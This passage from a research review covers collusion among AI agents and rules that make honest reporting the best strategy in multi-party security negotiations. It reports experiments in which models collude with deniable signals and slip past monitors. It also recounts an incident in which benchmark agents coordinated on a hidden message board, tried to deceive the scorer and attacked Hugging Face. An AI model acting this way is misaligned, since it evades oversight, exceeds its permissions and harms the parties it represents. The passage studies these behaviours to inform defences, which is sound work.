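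All messages were public, though each agent also kept private notes. At any point in the 15 rounds, a schemer could privately and irrevocably name one agent as its accomplice, or declare that there was none. The pair succeeded only if both schemers named each other. In one condition, the schemers also received advice to use deniable signals that fitted the work. In the other, they had to find their own method. The researchers ran 30 trials for each combination of model, group size and condition.

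| Model and condition | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no advice | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with advice | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no advice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with advice | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1, no advice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, with advice | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Both schemers guess at random | 25% | 6% | 3% |

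Only Gemini found a method by itself. Claude often held back because of the risk of detection, but it succeeded in most trials once it had advice. A model's failure to collude without help is therefore weak evidence of what it could do for a party that writes better instructions. GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other schemer to reveal itself, and even with advice it did no better than chance in the largest groups.

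The honest agents never flagged a schemer. Separate monitoring programs also missed most of the successful pairs that had received no advice. When set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest agents, the monitors caught between 17 and 45 per cent of these pairs, depending on the version. Some monitors had read the full public conversation after it ended.

A second experiment helps explain why. One agent could send a message inviting an accomplice to help take points from a victim, and a "cop" who saw the message could deduct up to 35 points from the sender. The sender and accomplice would each end with 80 points if they both took from the victim, or 40 if neither did, so the sender still gained from colluding even after the maximum deduction. The researchers supplied 21 vague messages and tested each in 30 trials. Accomplices joined in almost as often after a vague invitation as after a direct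 one, but the cops deducted less for vague invitations.

In their written reasoning, the cops identified the vague message as an attempt at collusion in 81 to 99 per cent of cases. When they held back, they said the sender could deny it. A mediator in a security negotiation might likewise suspect that two laboratories are coordinating but have too little evidence to exclude either.

Models found it harder to write a useful hint than to recognise one. On a 1-to-7 scale of directness, none of the Gemini messages that sought cooperation scored 4 or below on the first attempt, and Claude wrote only nine such messages in 50 trials. Kaushik and colleagues then let the sender play 50 rounds and see the result of each. Messages became less direct, and Claude and Gemini earned more, though GPT-5.1 gained little. Agents that negotiate the same kind of contract every week would have similar opportunities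 to practise.

These experiments did not test security negotiation. They used a simulated chat and artificial points, and the models were told to look for an accomplice. The results show that some models can collude under observation, but not how often agents would look for an accomplice without being told to.

### What happens when two agents get a private channel

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, come closer to measuring that inclination. They had groups of agents work together on tasks such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings and moving patients through hospitals. In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel as well as the public one. The researchers did not tell the agents to collude or hint that they should, and the instructions were otherwise the same as in a control group without the channel. In separate trials, the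 researchers told the pair to maximise their own combined reward.

The researchers measured both what the agents said and what they did. Another model rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. To assess actions, the researchers calculated how far each agent's reward fell short of what it could have earned by choosing differently, given what everyone else did. If the pair's average shortfall is smaller than the other agents', the paper calls the difference a coalition advantage. Agents may discuss a plot without carrying it out, or favour each other without saying anything suspicious.

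| Change after adding a private channel, 19 models | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained any advantage | 11 | 15 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

Small random changes would push about half of the 19 models above zero, so finding 11 there is weak evidence of an effect. Averaged across the models, the rating for collusive talk clearly increased, by 0.51 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The average advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment does not show that the private channel changed what the agents did. Nakamura and colleagues call this gap between what agents say and what they do "collusion on paper".

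The increase in talk may also overstate the problem. In the paper's example of a private message without prompting, one agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests avoiding duplicated work, as honest colleagues also do. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the study cannot separate the effect of that extra room from that of secrecy.

In the hospital task, most agents ran departments, while one, the provisioner, controlled shared supplies. When the researchers did instruct agents to collude, groups that included the provisioner achieved their aims more reliably. When told to damage the overall result even at their own expense, these groups raised the system's normalised shortfall to between 0.16 and 0.3, from a usual range of about 0.04 to 0.09. Groups of departments alone had fewer ways to influence the outcome. By analogy, a colluding mediator,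 or a party that controls the resource everyone wants, is probably more dangerous in a security negotiation than two colluding minor participants.

The study also tested false corroboration by having several agents repeat the false claim that one colleague was away all week. The others' belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, although the damage to the final meeting schedule was smaller. When each dishonest agent spread a claim about a different colleague, belief often stayed low in networks where honest agents could easily check with one another. Similarly, two laboratories that tell the hospital the same lie would be more likely to be believed than two that tell different lies.

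Most teams in *COLOSSEUM* used a single model for every agent, so the results do not show whether copies of one model collude more readily than different models do. The tasks also gave all the agents a common goal. Agents in a security negotiation start with partly opposed goals, which could make collusion harder for some pairs and give others more incentive to collude.

### Groups that divide the work

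One question about collusion in larger groups is whether they need a leader. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network and an online marketplace with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones. On the network, the malicious agents tried to spread false news. In the marketplace, they posed as buyers and sellers and used fake reviews, sales and refunds to promote fraudulent products. The researchers ran each experiment ten times, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model.

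In some runs, a leader assigned tasks to the group, and in others the agents decided for themselves how to help one another. The leaderless groups did more harm in both settings, measured by the reach of false posts and by fraudulent sales and profit. According to Ren and colleagues, agents in leaderless groups tried a wider range of tactics, whereas a leader made the group's behaviour more uniform. Removing a ringleader may therefore not stop a group that can coordinate without one.

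The leaderless agents could recognise one another's posts and read other members' reflections on what had worked, so they did not have to find their accomplices as Kaushik's schemers did. The harm fell when the researchers removed the shared reflections. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for purely tacit collusion, but it suggests that exchanging lessons can be as useful to a group as receiving orders.

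With the group's total activity held constant, false posts also drew more engagement as the number of malicious agents rose from 1 to 100, although each additional agent eventually added less. An organisation that runs many agents under different names could benefit in the same way, for instance by posting dozens of apparently independent complaints about a strict access rule. The simulation did not include negotiations over such rules.

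### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident happened on real systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board on an internal software repository. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

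Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their records for how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

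Besides sharing tips, the agents divided up work. One agent became a central organiser and, while active, issued roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Others specialised, recruited helpers and passed on their notes. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the group. METR attributes the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". At least one agent refused to join, calling the activity malicious.

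Those sacrifices are the part of the incident most relevant to negotiation, because an agent that will fail its own assignment to help other agents might also give up its party's requirements to help an agent on the other side. The agents were not instructed to do any of this. Each was told to use only the specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another approach.

The incident is nevertheless limited evidence about negotiating agents. The agents in it all worked for one developer, represented no opposing parties and had no terms to settle. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Helping another agent usually served a shared goal, a passing score, whereas a hospital's agent and a laboratory's agent have much less in common.

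An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. METR did not investigate this. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and these sometimes made mistakes. The records cover most, but not all, of the relevant activity. Despite these limits, there is little doubt that the agents under investigation coordinated on a large scale, but why they did so is less certain.

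### Do the experiments provoke the collusion they find?

Some experiments find collusion because researchers ask for it. This is plainly true of *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, which told each malicious agent that it belonged to a malicious group and should spread misinformation. It is partly true of *Who Else Is In?*, which gave the schemers their goal but, in one condition, no method. When Nakamura and colleagues left out the instruction to collude, they found more suspicious talk but no reliable change in actions. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that two ordinary agents will start cheating the parties they represent as soon as they can speak privately.

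The objection matters less if a party wants its agent to collude. A laboratory can write the same sort of instructions as a researcher, and it has more to gain from them. Two laboratories could tell their agents to coordinate against the hospital, and the experiments with explicit instructions directly test whether agents can do this without being caught. Several models could do much of what such a plan would require.

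An honest hospital might worry instead that its own agent will collude without being told to. The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence that agents can do something like this, since OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. The incentives may explain their behaviour, because the agents had impossible tasks, a score to reach and, in some cases, several days to reach it. Real organisations create similar incentives. A hospital might unknowingly give its agent requirements that no laboratory could meet, and reward it only for signed agreements.

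Tests may also understate the problem, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. They found that private channels had no reliable effect on actions, but that result is an average over 19 models on short tasks. It does not rule out an effect in a particular model, or in agents that deal with each other for months.

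## Can the rules of negotiation make honesty the best strategy, even for coalitions?

Colluding agents are hard to catch, and the monitors that Kaushik and colleagues tested missed most of the pairs that had found each other without advice. A mediator could instead look for rules under which agents gain nothing by lying. A set of rules, or mechanism, is strategy-proof if no single party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is group-strategy-proof if no group can misreport so that some members gain and none loses. Honesty would then be an agent's best choice, so it would not have to guess what the others will report.

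Some rules do make honesty the best strategy even for coalitions, but only for narrow kinds of problem. The main results are theorems about voting, trade and auctions, which also apply to security policies when the theorems' assumptions hold. There are few practical tests, and those closest to security negotiation concern who may see photos and other shared content on social networks.

### Why ranking the policies is not enough

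Suppose a hospital, a clinic and a laboratory each rank four policies for sharing scans. A policy earns 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a fourth, and the highest total wins.

| Policy | Hospital | Clinic | Laboratory, honest | Total | Laboratory, lying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis in a secure room | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Encrypted copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
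| Unencrypted copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Public release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If everyone reports honestly, the secure room wins. The laboratory can get encrypted copies, its real favourite, by claiming that it would rather see the scans published than work in the secure room. Unencrypted copies and public release could not have won, but their presence on the list let the laboratory rank the secure room below them. If the list had contained only the secure room and encrypted copies, the hospital and the clinic would have outvoted the laboratory whatever it reported.

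A cleverer scoring system would not solve the problem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no rule is strategy-proof if all of these conditions hold:

- The rule always selects a single policy, without using chance or payments.
- At least three different policies can win.
- The parties may rank the policies in any order.
- No party is a dictator, meaning one that always gets its favourite among the policies that can win.

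The theorem guarantees only that some party could gain by lying under some combination of preferences. But software can search for these opportunities with little computation. Four policies can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an agent that can guess what the others will report can try every ranking.

Gligor and colleagues drew this consequence for access policies in the early 2000s, using a related theorem by Kenneth Arrow on merging several rankings into one. They observed that a party could influence a negotiation by proposing extra policies, even infeasible ones, and concluded that each party must also state numerically how strongly it prefers each policy. These numbers help a mediator see when a small loss for one party would bring a large gain for another, but they do not make the parties honest. The Nash rule uses numbers, and the hospital still gained by claiming a limit of 14 months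 instead of 24. Gibbard's proof covers any kind of report, including numerical ones, as long as the rule uses neither chance nor payments.

Some designs offer a weaker property that is easy to mistake for honesty. *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media* (Such and Rovatsos, 2014) describes a negotiation between two people who appear in the same photo and disagree about who may see it. Each person's agent scores every possible audience by how close it is to its user's preferred privacy policy, and the rule selects the audience with the highest product of the two scores. In one example, the users disagree about two contacts. Admitting one of them scores 9 for the first user and 7.5 for the second, a product of 67.5. Admitting both scores 6 and 10, a product of 60.

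Such and Rovatsos call the strategy behind this rule stable because, given the scores, neither agent can do better by proposing something else. But the second user could gain by misreporting scores. If that user's agent reported 5 instead of 7.5 for admitting one contact, the product would fall to 45 and the rule would admit both, which the second user really scores at 10. Their design allows less misreporting than most, since software can use what two people have already posted to estimate how close they are. A mediator between a hospital and a laboratory has no comparable record of what each wants.

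### Why two-sided bargaining loses good deals

Payments escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but they run into another limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller and one buyer who each know only their own valuation. Suppose the laboratory wants to pay the hospital for permission to take copies out of the building. The permission costs the hospital something in risk and is worth something to the laboratory. Neither figure reveals anything about the other, and the possible figures overlap, so the deal may or may not be worthwhile. No mechanism can then do all of the following:

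- let the deal go ahead exactly when it is worth more to the laboratory than it costs the hospital;
- make honesty each party's best response when the other is honest;
- ensure that neither party expects to lose by taking part;
- work without money from outside.

The laboratory has no reason to understate its valuation if it pays whatever cost the hospital reports, because its own report then affects only whether the deal happens. Likewise, the hospital has no reason to overstate its cost if it receives whatever value the laboratory reports. But the payments don't balance. If the cost is $40,000 and the value is $70,000, the laboratory pays $40,000 and the hospital receives $70,000. Somebody else has to supply the other $30,000, which is the entire gain from the deal.

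Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals must fail. If the laboratory's value and the hospital's cost are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100,000, the best mechanism allows the deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25,000. This blocks 44 per cent of worthwhile deals. The blocked deals are the least valuable, so the parties still get 84 per cent of the possible gain. A breakdown between two well-designed agents therefore doesn't prove that either malfunctioned.

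The theorem does not apply when everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If the permission can never cost the hospital more than $30,000 and is always worth at least $50,000 to the laboratory, a fixed price of $40,000 works and neither party needs to report anything. The hospital and the laboratory usually disagree over how many months the laboratory may keep the scans. In that dispute, each side is uncertain about the other's limit, which is closer to the case where the theorem applies.

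### The median rule for a single term

Honesty is much easier to achieve when the parties negotiate one term whose values have a natural order. Suppose the hospital, the laboratory and a software company share records of attempted break-ins and must agree on how long to keep them. The hospital wants 10 days, the laboratory 30 and the company 90. Each has single-peaked preferences, meaning that it has one favourite period and likes other periods less the further above or further below it they are. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, because it assumes that a party could rank the periods in any order. Here, for example, no party would prefer both 10 and 90 days to 30.

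Averaging the three reports gives 43.3 days. The company can get the 90 days it wants by reporting 230, since (10 + 30 + 230) / 3 = 90. If reports must lie between 0 and 365 days, the hospital and the laboratory cannot prevent this by exaggerating too, because even if they both report 0, the company can still get 90 days by reporting 270.

The median, or middle report, is 30 days, and it stays at 30 if the company reports 230. The hospital cannot pull it lower, since its report is already below the median, and the laboratory already gets the 30 days it wants. The median is also group-strategy-proof, because raising it above 30 days would require a party that wants 30 days or fewer to report more than 30, and that party would end up worse off. Lowering it would require a party that wants 30 days or more to report fewer than 30, which would also leave that party worse off.

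But the definition of group-strategy-proofness doesn't cover bribes. Suppose each extra day is worth $2,000 to the company and costs the laboratory $1,000. If the laboratory also reports 90, the median rises to 90, so the company gains $120,000 and the laboratory loses $60,000. If the company secretly paid the laboratory $90,000, each would be $30,000 better off, and the hospital would have to accept 80 days more than it wanted.

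Another simple rule is to adopt the strictest report, which would set the period at 10 days. This rule is also group-strategy-proof here, because the hospital already gets the period it prefers and the others could only shorten it further. McDaniel and Prakash similarly required a person to meet the access conditions of every policy. Such a rule protects the most cautious party but gives no weight to the others' needs. If the laboratory cannot study an attack in 10 days, it may decline to share its records at all.

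Requirements weaken both rules. If a law forbids the hospital from keeping the records for more than 10 days, a median of 30 is useless to it. The mediator could exclude every period that breaks a stated requirement and then take the allowed value nearest the median. But the company could then claim that it cannot use records kept for fewer than 60 days. The result would be 60, which the company prefers to 30. The median gives parties a reason to report their favourites honestly, but a party that can veto outcomes can gain by inventing a requirement. Unless somebody can check requirements against evidence, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only when parties report their preferences.

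With only two parties, there is no middle report, so the mediator needs a third number that neither party controls. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that honesty remains the best strategy when fixed values are added to the reports before taking the median. Suppose the hospital and the laboratory agree on a default of 18 months for the scans. If one wants less than 18 and the other wants more, the result is 18. The result changes only if both want less or both want more. Honesty is the best strategy largely because the rule uses so little of what the parties report, which leaves most of the influence with whoever chooses the default.

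### Several terms and traded votes

A security policy usually has many terms. If each term has two options, a mediator can let the majority decide each one separately. This rule is still strategy-proof for a single party as long as its view on one term does not depend on the outcome of another, but it is no longer group-strategy-proof.

Suppose the hospital, the laboratory and the company each ask for one exemption from a shared policy. The hospital wants a longer retention period, the laboratory wants to store data abroad, and the company wants to admit contractors. Each party values its own exemption at 5 and blocking each of the others at 1.

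| Votes | Exemptions granted | Hospital's gain | Laboratory's gain | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Laboratory and company support each other's exemption | storage abroad, contractors | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The laboratory and the company benefit, but the hospital loses, and the shared policy now has two security holes that a majority in truth opposed. The votes would look normal. Such trades are not always harmful, and the best agreements often require parties to concede on the issues they care least about. A mediator that sees only the votes cannot tell an acceptable trade from collusion, because the difference depends on whether the parties disclosed the trade and whom it harms.

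A single party may also have reason to lie if its preference on one term depends on another. The hospital might accept a retention period of 90 days for encrypted records but only 10 for unencrypted ones. If the mediator settles retention and encryption separately, the hospital has no single honest answer about the period, and its best report depends on how it expects the others to vote on encryption. Having the parties rank complete policies avoids that problem, but they then have three or more policies to rank, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

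### Charging parties for their influence

Payments can make honesty the best strategy without requiring the options to have an order. The Clarke tax, named after the economist Edward Clarke, charges each party for the harm that its report causes the others. The mediator adds up the reported values and selects the policy with the highest total. It then recalculates the result without each party's report in turn. If a different policy would have won, that party pays what the others lose because its report changed the outcome, according to their own reports. Otherwise it pays nothing.

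Suppose two laboratories want a lenient policy for the hospital's scans. Laboratory A values it at 30 more than a strict one, and laboratory B at 20 more. The hospital values the strict policy at 80 more than the lenient one. Each gain in the table is relative to a strict policy with no tax paid.

| Report of laboratory A | Report of laboratory B | Policy selected | Tax | A's gain | B's gain | Hospital's gain |
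|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | strict | hospital pays 50 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 100 | 20 | lenient | A pays 60 | −30 | 20 | −80 |
| 60 | 60 | lenient | A and B pay 20 each | 10 | 0 | −80 |
| 100 | 100 | lenient | none | 30 | 20 | −80 |

With honest reports, the strict policy wins by 80 to 50. The hospital pays 50 because the laboratories together prefer the lenient policy by that amount. This is less than the 80 it would lose by giving way. If laboratory A alone reports 100, the lenient policy wins by 120 to 80. Without A, the strict policy would have won by 80 to 20, so A pays the difference of 60 for a benefit of 30 and would have done better to tell the truth.

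If both laboratories report 100, either report alone would have been enough to win. The mediator therefore calculates that neither changed the result, and neither pays. The lenient policy wins, although the laboratories gain 50 from it and the hospital loses 80. Because the hospital no longer pays the tax, it is only 30 worse off than under honest reporting, but its patients lose the protection of the strict policy. The laboratories also do better with a large lie than a moderate one, because they still owe some tax if they report 60 each but owe nothing once both reports reach 80.

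*Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks* (Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci, 2009) applied the Clarke tax to content that several people own together, such as a group photo. The owners bid on how widely to share it and pay the tax in a currency internal to the system. The design also rewards users for recognising others as co-owners, and the researchers built a trial application for Facebook. *PANO* (Ulusoy and Yolum, 2018) developed this into an auction in which agents bid on users' behalf. It limits bid sizes and lets users spend currency earned with one group only within that group.

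A limit on bids would make collusion between the two laboratories less profitable. If no report could exceed 50, two reports of 50 would still win, but each laboratory would pay 30, so A would gain nothing and B would take a loss. However, the limit would also keep the hospital from reporting more than 50 of its real 80. That is no more than the laboratories' honest total, so the strict policy would no longer be sure to win.

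### One party under several names

The two laboratories have to trust each other. If both agree to report 100 and A reports its true 30 instead, the lenient policy still wins, but B owes a tax of 50 for a benefit of 20. A party can avoid this risk by registering under two names. Laboratory A could report 100 under each name and get the lenient policy without B's help and without owing any tax.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied this problem for auctions of several goods, where the standard rule is a generalisation of the Clarke tax. They showed that bidders can gain under this rule by using several identities, and that no rule can prevent such gains in every case while always giving the goods to those who value them most. They also found that the standard rule is safe if each additional participant adds less to the total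 gain when more participants are already present.

The scans example does not meet that condition. With only the hospital taking part, the mediator selects the strict policy. Adding one participant who reports 100 for the lenient policy raises the highest available total by 20, from the hospital's 80 to 100. Adding a second raises it by another 100. False names are dangerous in such cases because several reports add up against one opponent. This situation is common when many parties want looser terms and one party holds the data.

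The median rule is vulnerable too. If the software company registers three times and reports 90 days each time, the reports are 10, 30, 90, 90 and 90, and the median is 90. The strictest-wins rule is less vulnerable, since extra copies of a lenient report don't change the result.

In *SoK*, a survey of economies in which software agents trade without a central platform, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) distinguish false names, where one participant uses several identities, from collusion between separate participants. Some auction designs protect against false names under certain conditions, for instance by fixing in advance how the goods may be divided and their minimum prices. Sun and colleagues stress that these guarantees do not extend to collusion. A mediator that carefully checks who owns each agent could stop laboratory A from voting twice, but not from making a deal with laboratory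 B.

### Limiting what a coalition can gain

Sun and colleagues also propose a measure of a mechanism's resistance to collusion. A mechanism is (τ, B)-collusion-resistant if no coalition of at most τ participants can raise its members' combined expected gain by more than B through the strategies under consideration. For the Clarke tax, B is 0 when τ is 1, because no party can gain by acting alone. In the example above, B must be at least 50 when τ is 2, because the two laboratories together gain 50 by colluding.

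Because the definition sums the members' gains, it covers bribes that group-strategy-proofness misses. The median rule fails this definition because the company and the laboratory together gain $60,000 when the company pays the laboratory to report 90 days. But the definition does not limit the harm to anyone outside the coalition. Two laboratories that gain 50 may take away protection worth 80 to the hospital, and a coalition's small gain could in principle come with a much larger loss to others. An alliance that shares sensitive data would need a separate limit on that loss.

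According to Sun and colleagues, current markets for agents offer little protection of this kind. Digital signatures and rules that require several signatures control who may authorise a transaction, but they do not limit what participants can gain by coordinating. These markets mostly handle payments and paid tasks, so this is indirect evidence about security policies.

Economists have designed mechanisms that take collusion into account. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, modelled colluders who make a secret side contract without knowing each other's private information. These colluders face the same problem as the mediator, because they must get honest reports from each other before they can coordinate their lies. A mechanism is collusion-proof if no side contract of this kind improves on honesty. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof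 Implementation*, showed that in many situations with risk-neutral parties, meaning parties that care only about their average gain, a designer can achieve as much against colluders as against parties that act separately.

A mediator can discourage joint lying by charging the likely colluders as a group. Suppose it charges the two laboratories a combined 80, the harm to the hospital, whenever the lenient policy wins. Lying together would then cost them 80 for a joint benefit of 50. However, the mediator must know which parties might collude. The charge also shifts the incentive to lie into the group. If the lenient policy were really worth 50 to A and 40 to B, it would be the right choice, but the laboratories would have to divide the charge, and each would have a reason to understate its benefit.

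The economic models also assume that the designer knows roughly how likely each valuation is. An auctioneer may learn this from past sales, but an alliance that forms in a week to respond to an attack has few past negotiations to learn from. Its members may also join or leave together, which gives a coalition another way to apply pressure.

### Paying colluders to report each other

A mediator could also make the colluders distrust one another. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a scheme for groups of robots. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. The first plotter to make a valid report before the plot does damage receives the other plotters' deposits. The reporter must pay a further deposit, which it loses if the accusation proves false. The system's manager checks the accusation by watching whether the accused agents do what the reporter predicted.

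With n colluders and a deposit of D, a colluder who reports the others receives a reward of (n − 1) × D. In the scans example, laboratory B gains 20 from the plot, so it would do better to report A if the deposit were more than 20. Laboratory A might foresee this and never suggest the plot. The scheme does not need to detect collusion itself, which is useful when two colluding laboratories look just like two honest ones.

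Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation in which ten agents competed for tasks, each worth 100. Language models decided whether the agents would collude, either by deferring to one another over tasks to reduce outsiders' access, or by occupying key positions to block the others. Without a deposit, all the agents colluded. With the models at their most predictable setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000. DeepSeek-V3.2 agents still colluded 63 per cent of the time at 1,000 and needed a deposit of 2,000 to stop, over a quarter of what an honest agent earned in the whole run. When the researchers made the models' choices more random, collusion fell close to zero for every model only at a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000.

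The researchers also removed parts of the scheme to see which mattered. Removing the reporter's anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 from 63 to 85 per cent. Removing the reward raised GPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 from 53 to 67 per cent. Without the reward, DeepSeek's rate was still 53 per cent at a deposit of 4,000, so a heavy penalty was not enough to deter it.

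Other results from the study are weaker evidence. When two agents blocked the others, the share of tasks completed fell from 70.5 to 62.3 per cent, and it returned to 70.5 per cent when one of the two reported the plot. But the researchers had assigned that agent to report, so the result shows that a report would help, not that an agent would choose to make one. In a small physical test with two robot arms and a robot car, the agents offered each other shares of the profit for blocking a rival, but they avoided collusion once the scheme was in place. The agents had received descriptions of the scene, their roles and their goals, and none of them was negotiating security terms.

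Several features would make the scheme harder to use for security policies. One is that its anonymity fails in the smallest coalitions. Liu and colleagues hide the reporter's identity with a ring signature, a cryptographic method that proves a message came from some member of a group without revealing which one. They calculate that an outsider has a one-in-ten chance of naming the reporter among ten agents. But if only two laboratories know about a plot and one reports it, the other knows who did. Organisations that depend on each other for later projects might therefore stay silent to avoid retaliation.

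False accusations are another risk. An agent that falsely accuses m others wins m × D if the manager believes it and loses D if not. It therefore gains on average by lying when the probability of being believed exceeds 1 / (m + 1). This threshold is 50 per cent for one accused agent and 20 per cent for four, so accusing a larger group is more tempting. A robot manager can check an accusation by watching whether the accused robots block a corridor, but a mediator who hears that two laboratories secretly agreed to exaggerate has no such event to observe and would probably need the messages in which they made the plan.

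The scheme does nothing about a party with several names, since the reward for reporting itself would come from its own deposit. It also assumes an honest manager. A committee could take the manager's place, and Sun and colleagues calculate how large a bond its members would have to post to make bribery unprofitable. If a false decision needs t approvals, is worth g to the briber, and costs each corrupt member its bond with probability q, the bond must exceed

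g / (t × q).

For a decision worth $60,000 that needs three approvals, with a 20 per cent chance of punishment, the bond must exceed $100,000 per member. If corrupt decisions leave no evidence, the chance of punishment is close to zero and no realistic bond is large enough. Bonds also don't prevent honest mistakes that the members share. Sun and colleagues use a standard formula by which nine evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 average out mistakes only as well as 1.8 independent ones. Nine agents built on the same model could therefore add little protection against such mistakes.

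### What payments assume about the parties

The Clarke tax works only if security can be traded for money or something like it. A hospital that keeps a strict policy because the law requires it would have to pay 50 to do so. A rich company could outbid a small clinic for weaker protection without lying. The totals also include only the valuations of those who submit reports. If patients would lose 40 from a lenient policy and the hospital leaves this out of its valuation, the tax can select that policy even though everyone reported honestly.

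Somebody also has to receive the tax. If the mediator divides it between the laboratories, the laboratories gain by making it larger. Laboratory A could report 59 instead of 30, which would leave the strict policy in place and raise the hospital's tax from 50 to 79. If the mediator keeps the tax, it profits from inventing reports. The safest choice is to send the money to someone with no part in the negotiation, but then the parties lose it. Internal credits, like those in the social-network designs, avoid moving real money, but they work only if the parties expect to need them later.

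Each party must also know what the policies are worth to it. A hospital's security officer might confidently prefer a strict policy but have no basis for choosing 80 rather than 45, and with an estimate of 45 the laboratories would win. If an agent is built on a language model, another agent could also argue it into changing the figure. Sun and colleagues analyse this problem in a standard strategy-proof mechanism, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If persuasive messages can shift each bid by up to δ without changing any relevant fact, the auction can lose up to 2δ of the total value it should have achieved.

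The scans are open to the same kind of attack. Honest reports favour the strict policy by a margin of 30. If persuasion raises each laboratory's report by 11 and lowers the hospital's by 11, the lenient policy wins by 72 to 69, although no party meant to lie. The rule would still be strategy-proof, but that only makes honesty a party's best choice and doesn't guarantee that its agent reports what the party wants. Sun and colleagues suggest calculating each report from the party's private value and verified facts, using a formula fixed in advance, so that the other side's wording cannot affect it.

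### Parties that want to keep their reports secret

In security negotiation, disclosure is often harmful because an honest report may reveal which data a party considers sensitive or which weakness it fears. Standard mechanisms don't account for this harm. The Clarke tax leaks information even if the mediator keeps every report secret. When the hospital receives a bill for 50, it learns exactly how much the two laboratories together valued the lenient policy.

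In *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012) model parties that care about both the outcome and what it reveals about them. A rule can reward honesty only if a party's report influences the outcome, but that influence lets others infer something about the report. A party that cares enough about privacy may therefore lie even under a mechanism that is strategy-proof in the usual sense.

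Chen and colleagues' solution uses differential privacy, a technique that adds randomness so that changing one party's report changes the probability of any outcome only slightly. If a lie would not change the outcome, others would learn the same thing either way, so the party has no reason to lie. If the lie would change the outcome, the party would lose something noticeable by lying, while the randomness keeps its loss of privacy small. With the right amount of randomness, honesty is the better choice in both cases. Chen and colleagues designed such mechanisms for choosing between two options, for choosing a location, and for more general choices with payments. The payments can also reveal information, so for the general mechanism the researchers could show only that honesty is best on average over the random draws.

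This protection works best in large groups. Suppose a mediator counts the votes for a lenient and a strict policy, and adds enough random noise that one changed vote alters the probability of either result by a factor of at most 1.65. With a standard kind of noise, a vote of two to one produces the wrong result 39 per cent of the time, but a vote of 200 to 100 almost never does. Chen and colleagues likewise prove that their mechanisms approach the best possible result as the number of participants grows. Most security negotiations involve only a few organisations. They would need less noise if they cared little about secrecy, but they usually care about it a great deal.

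The mediator also has to keep the reports and the vote count secret, because the model covers only what the outcome reveals. Cryptographic methods can remove the need for a trusted mediator by letting the parties calculate a result together without showing their reports to anyone, but these methods do not hide what a party can infer from the result.

### Whether the parties believe the rule

A strategy-proof mechanism produces honest reports only if the parties know it is strategy-proof. People in bargaining experiments kept misrepresenting their valuations even when honesty was the better strategy, and people will write the instructions for many negotiating agents. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, note that participants who doubt a mechanism's incentives may behave unpredictably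 or refuse to take part. Unlike the median rule, a mechanism with taxes, random noise and rewards for informers is too complicated to explain in a minute.

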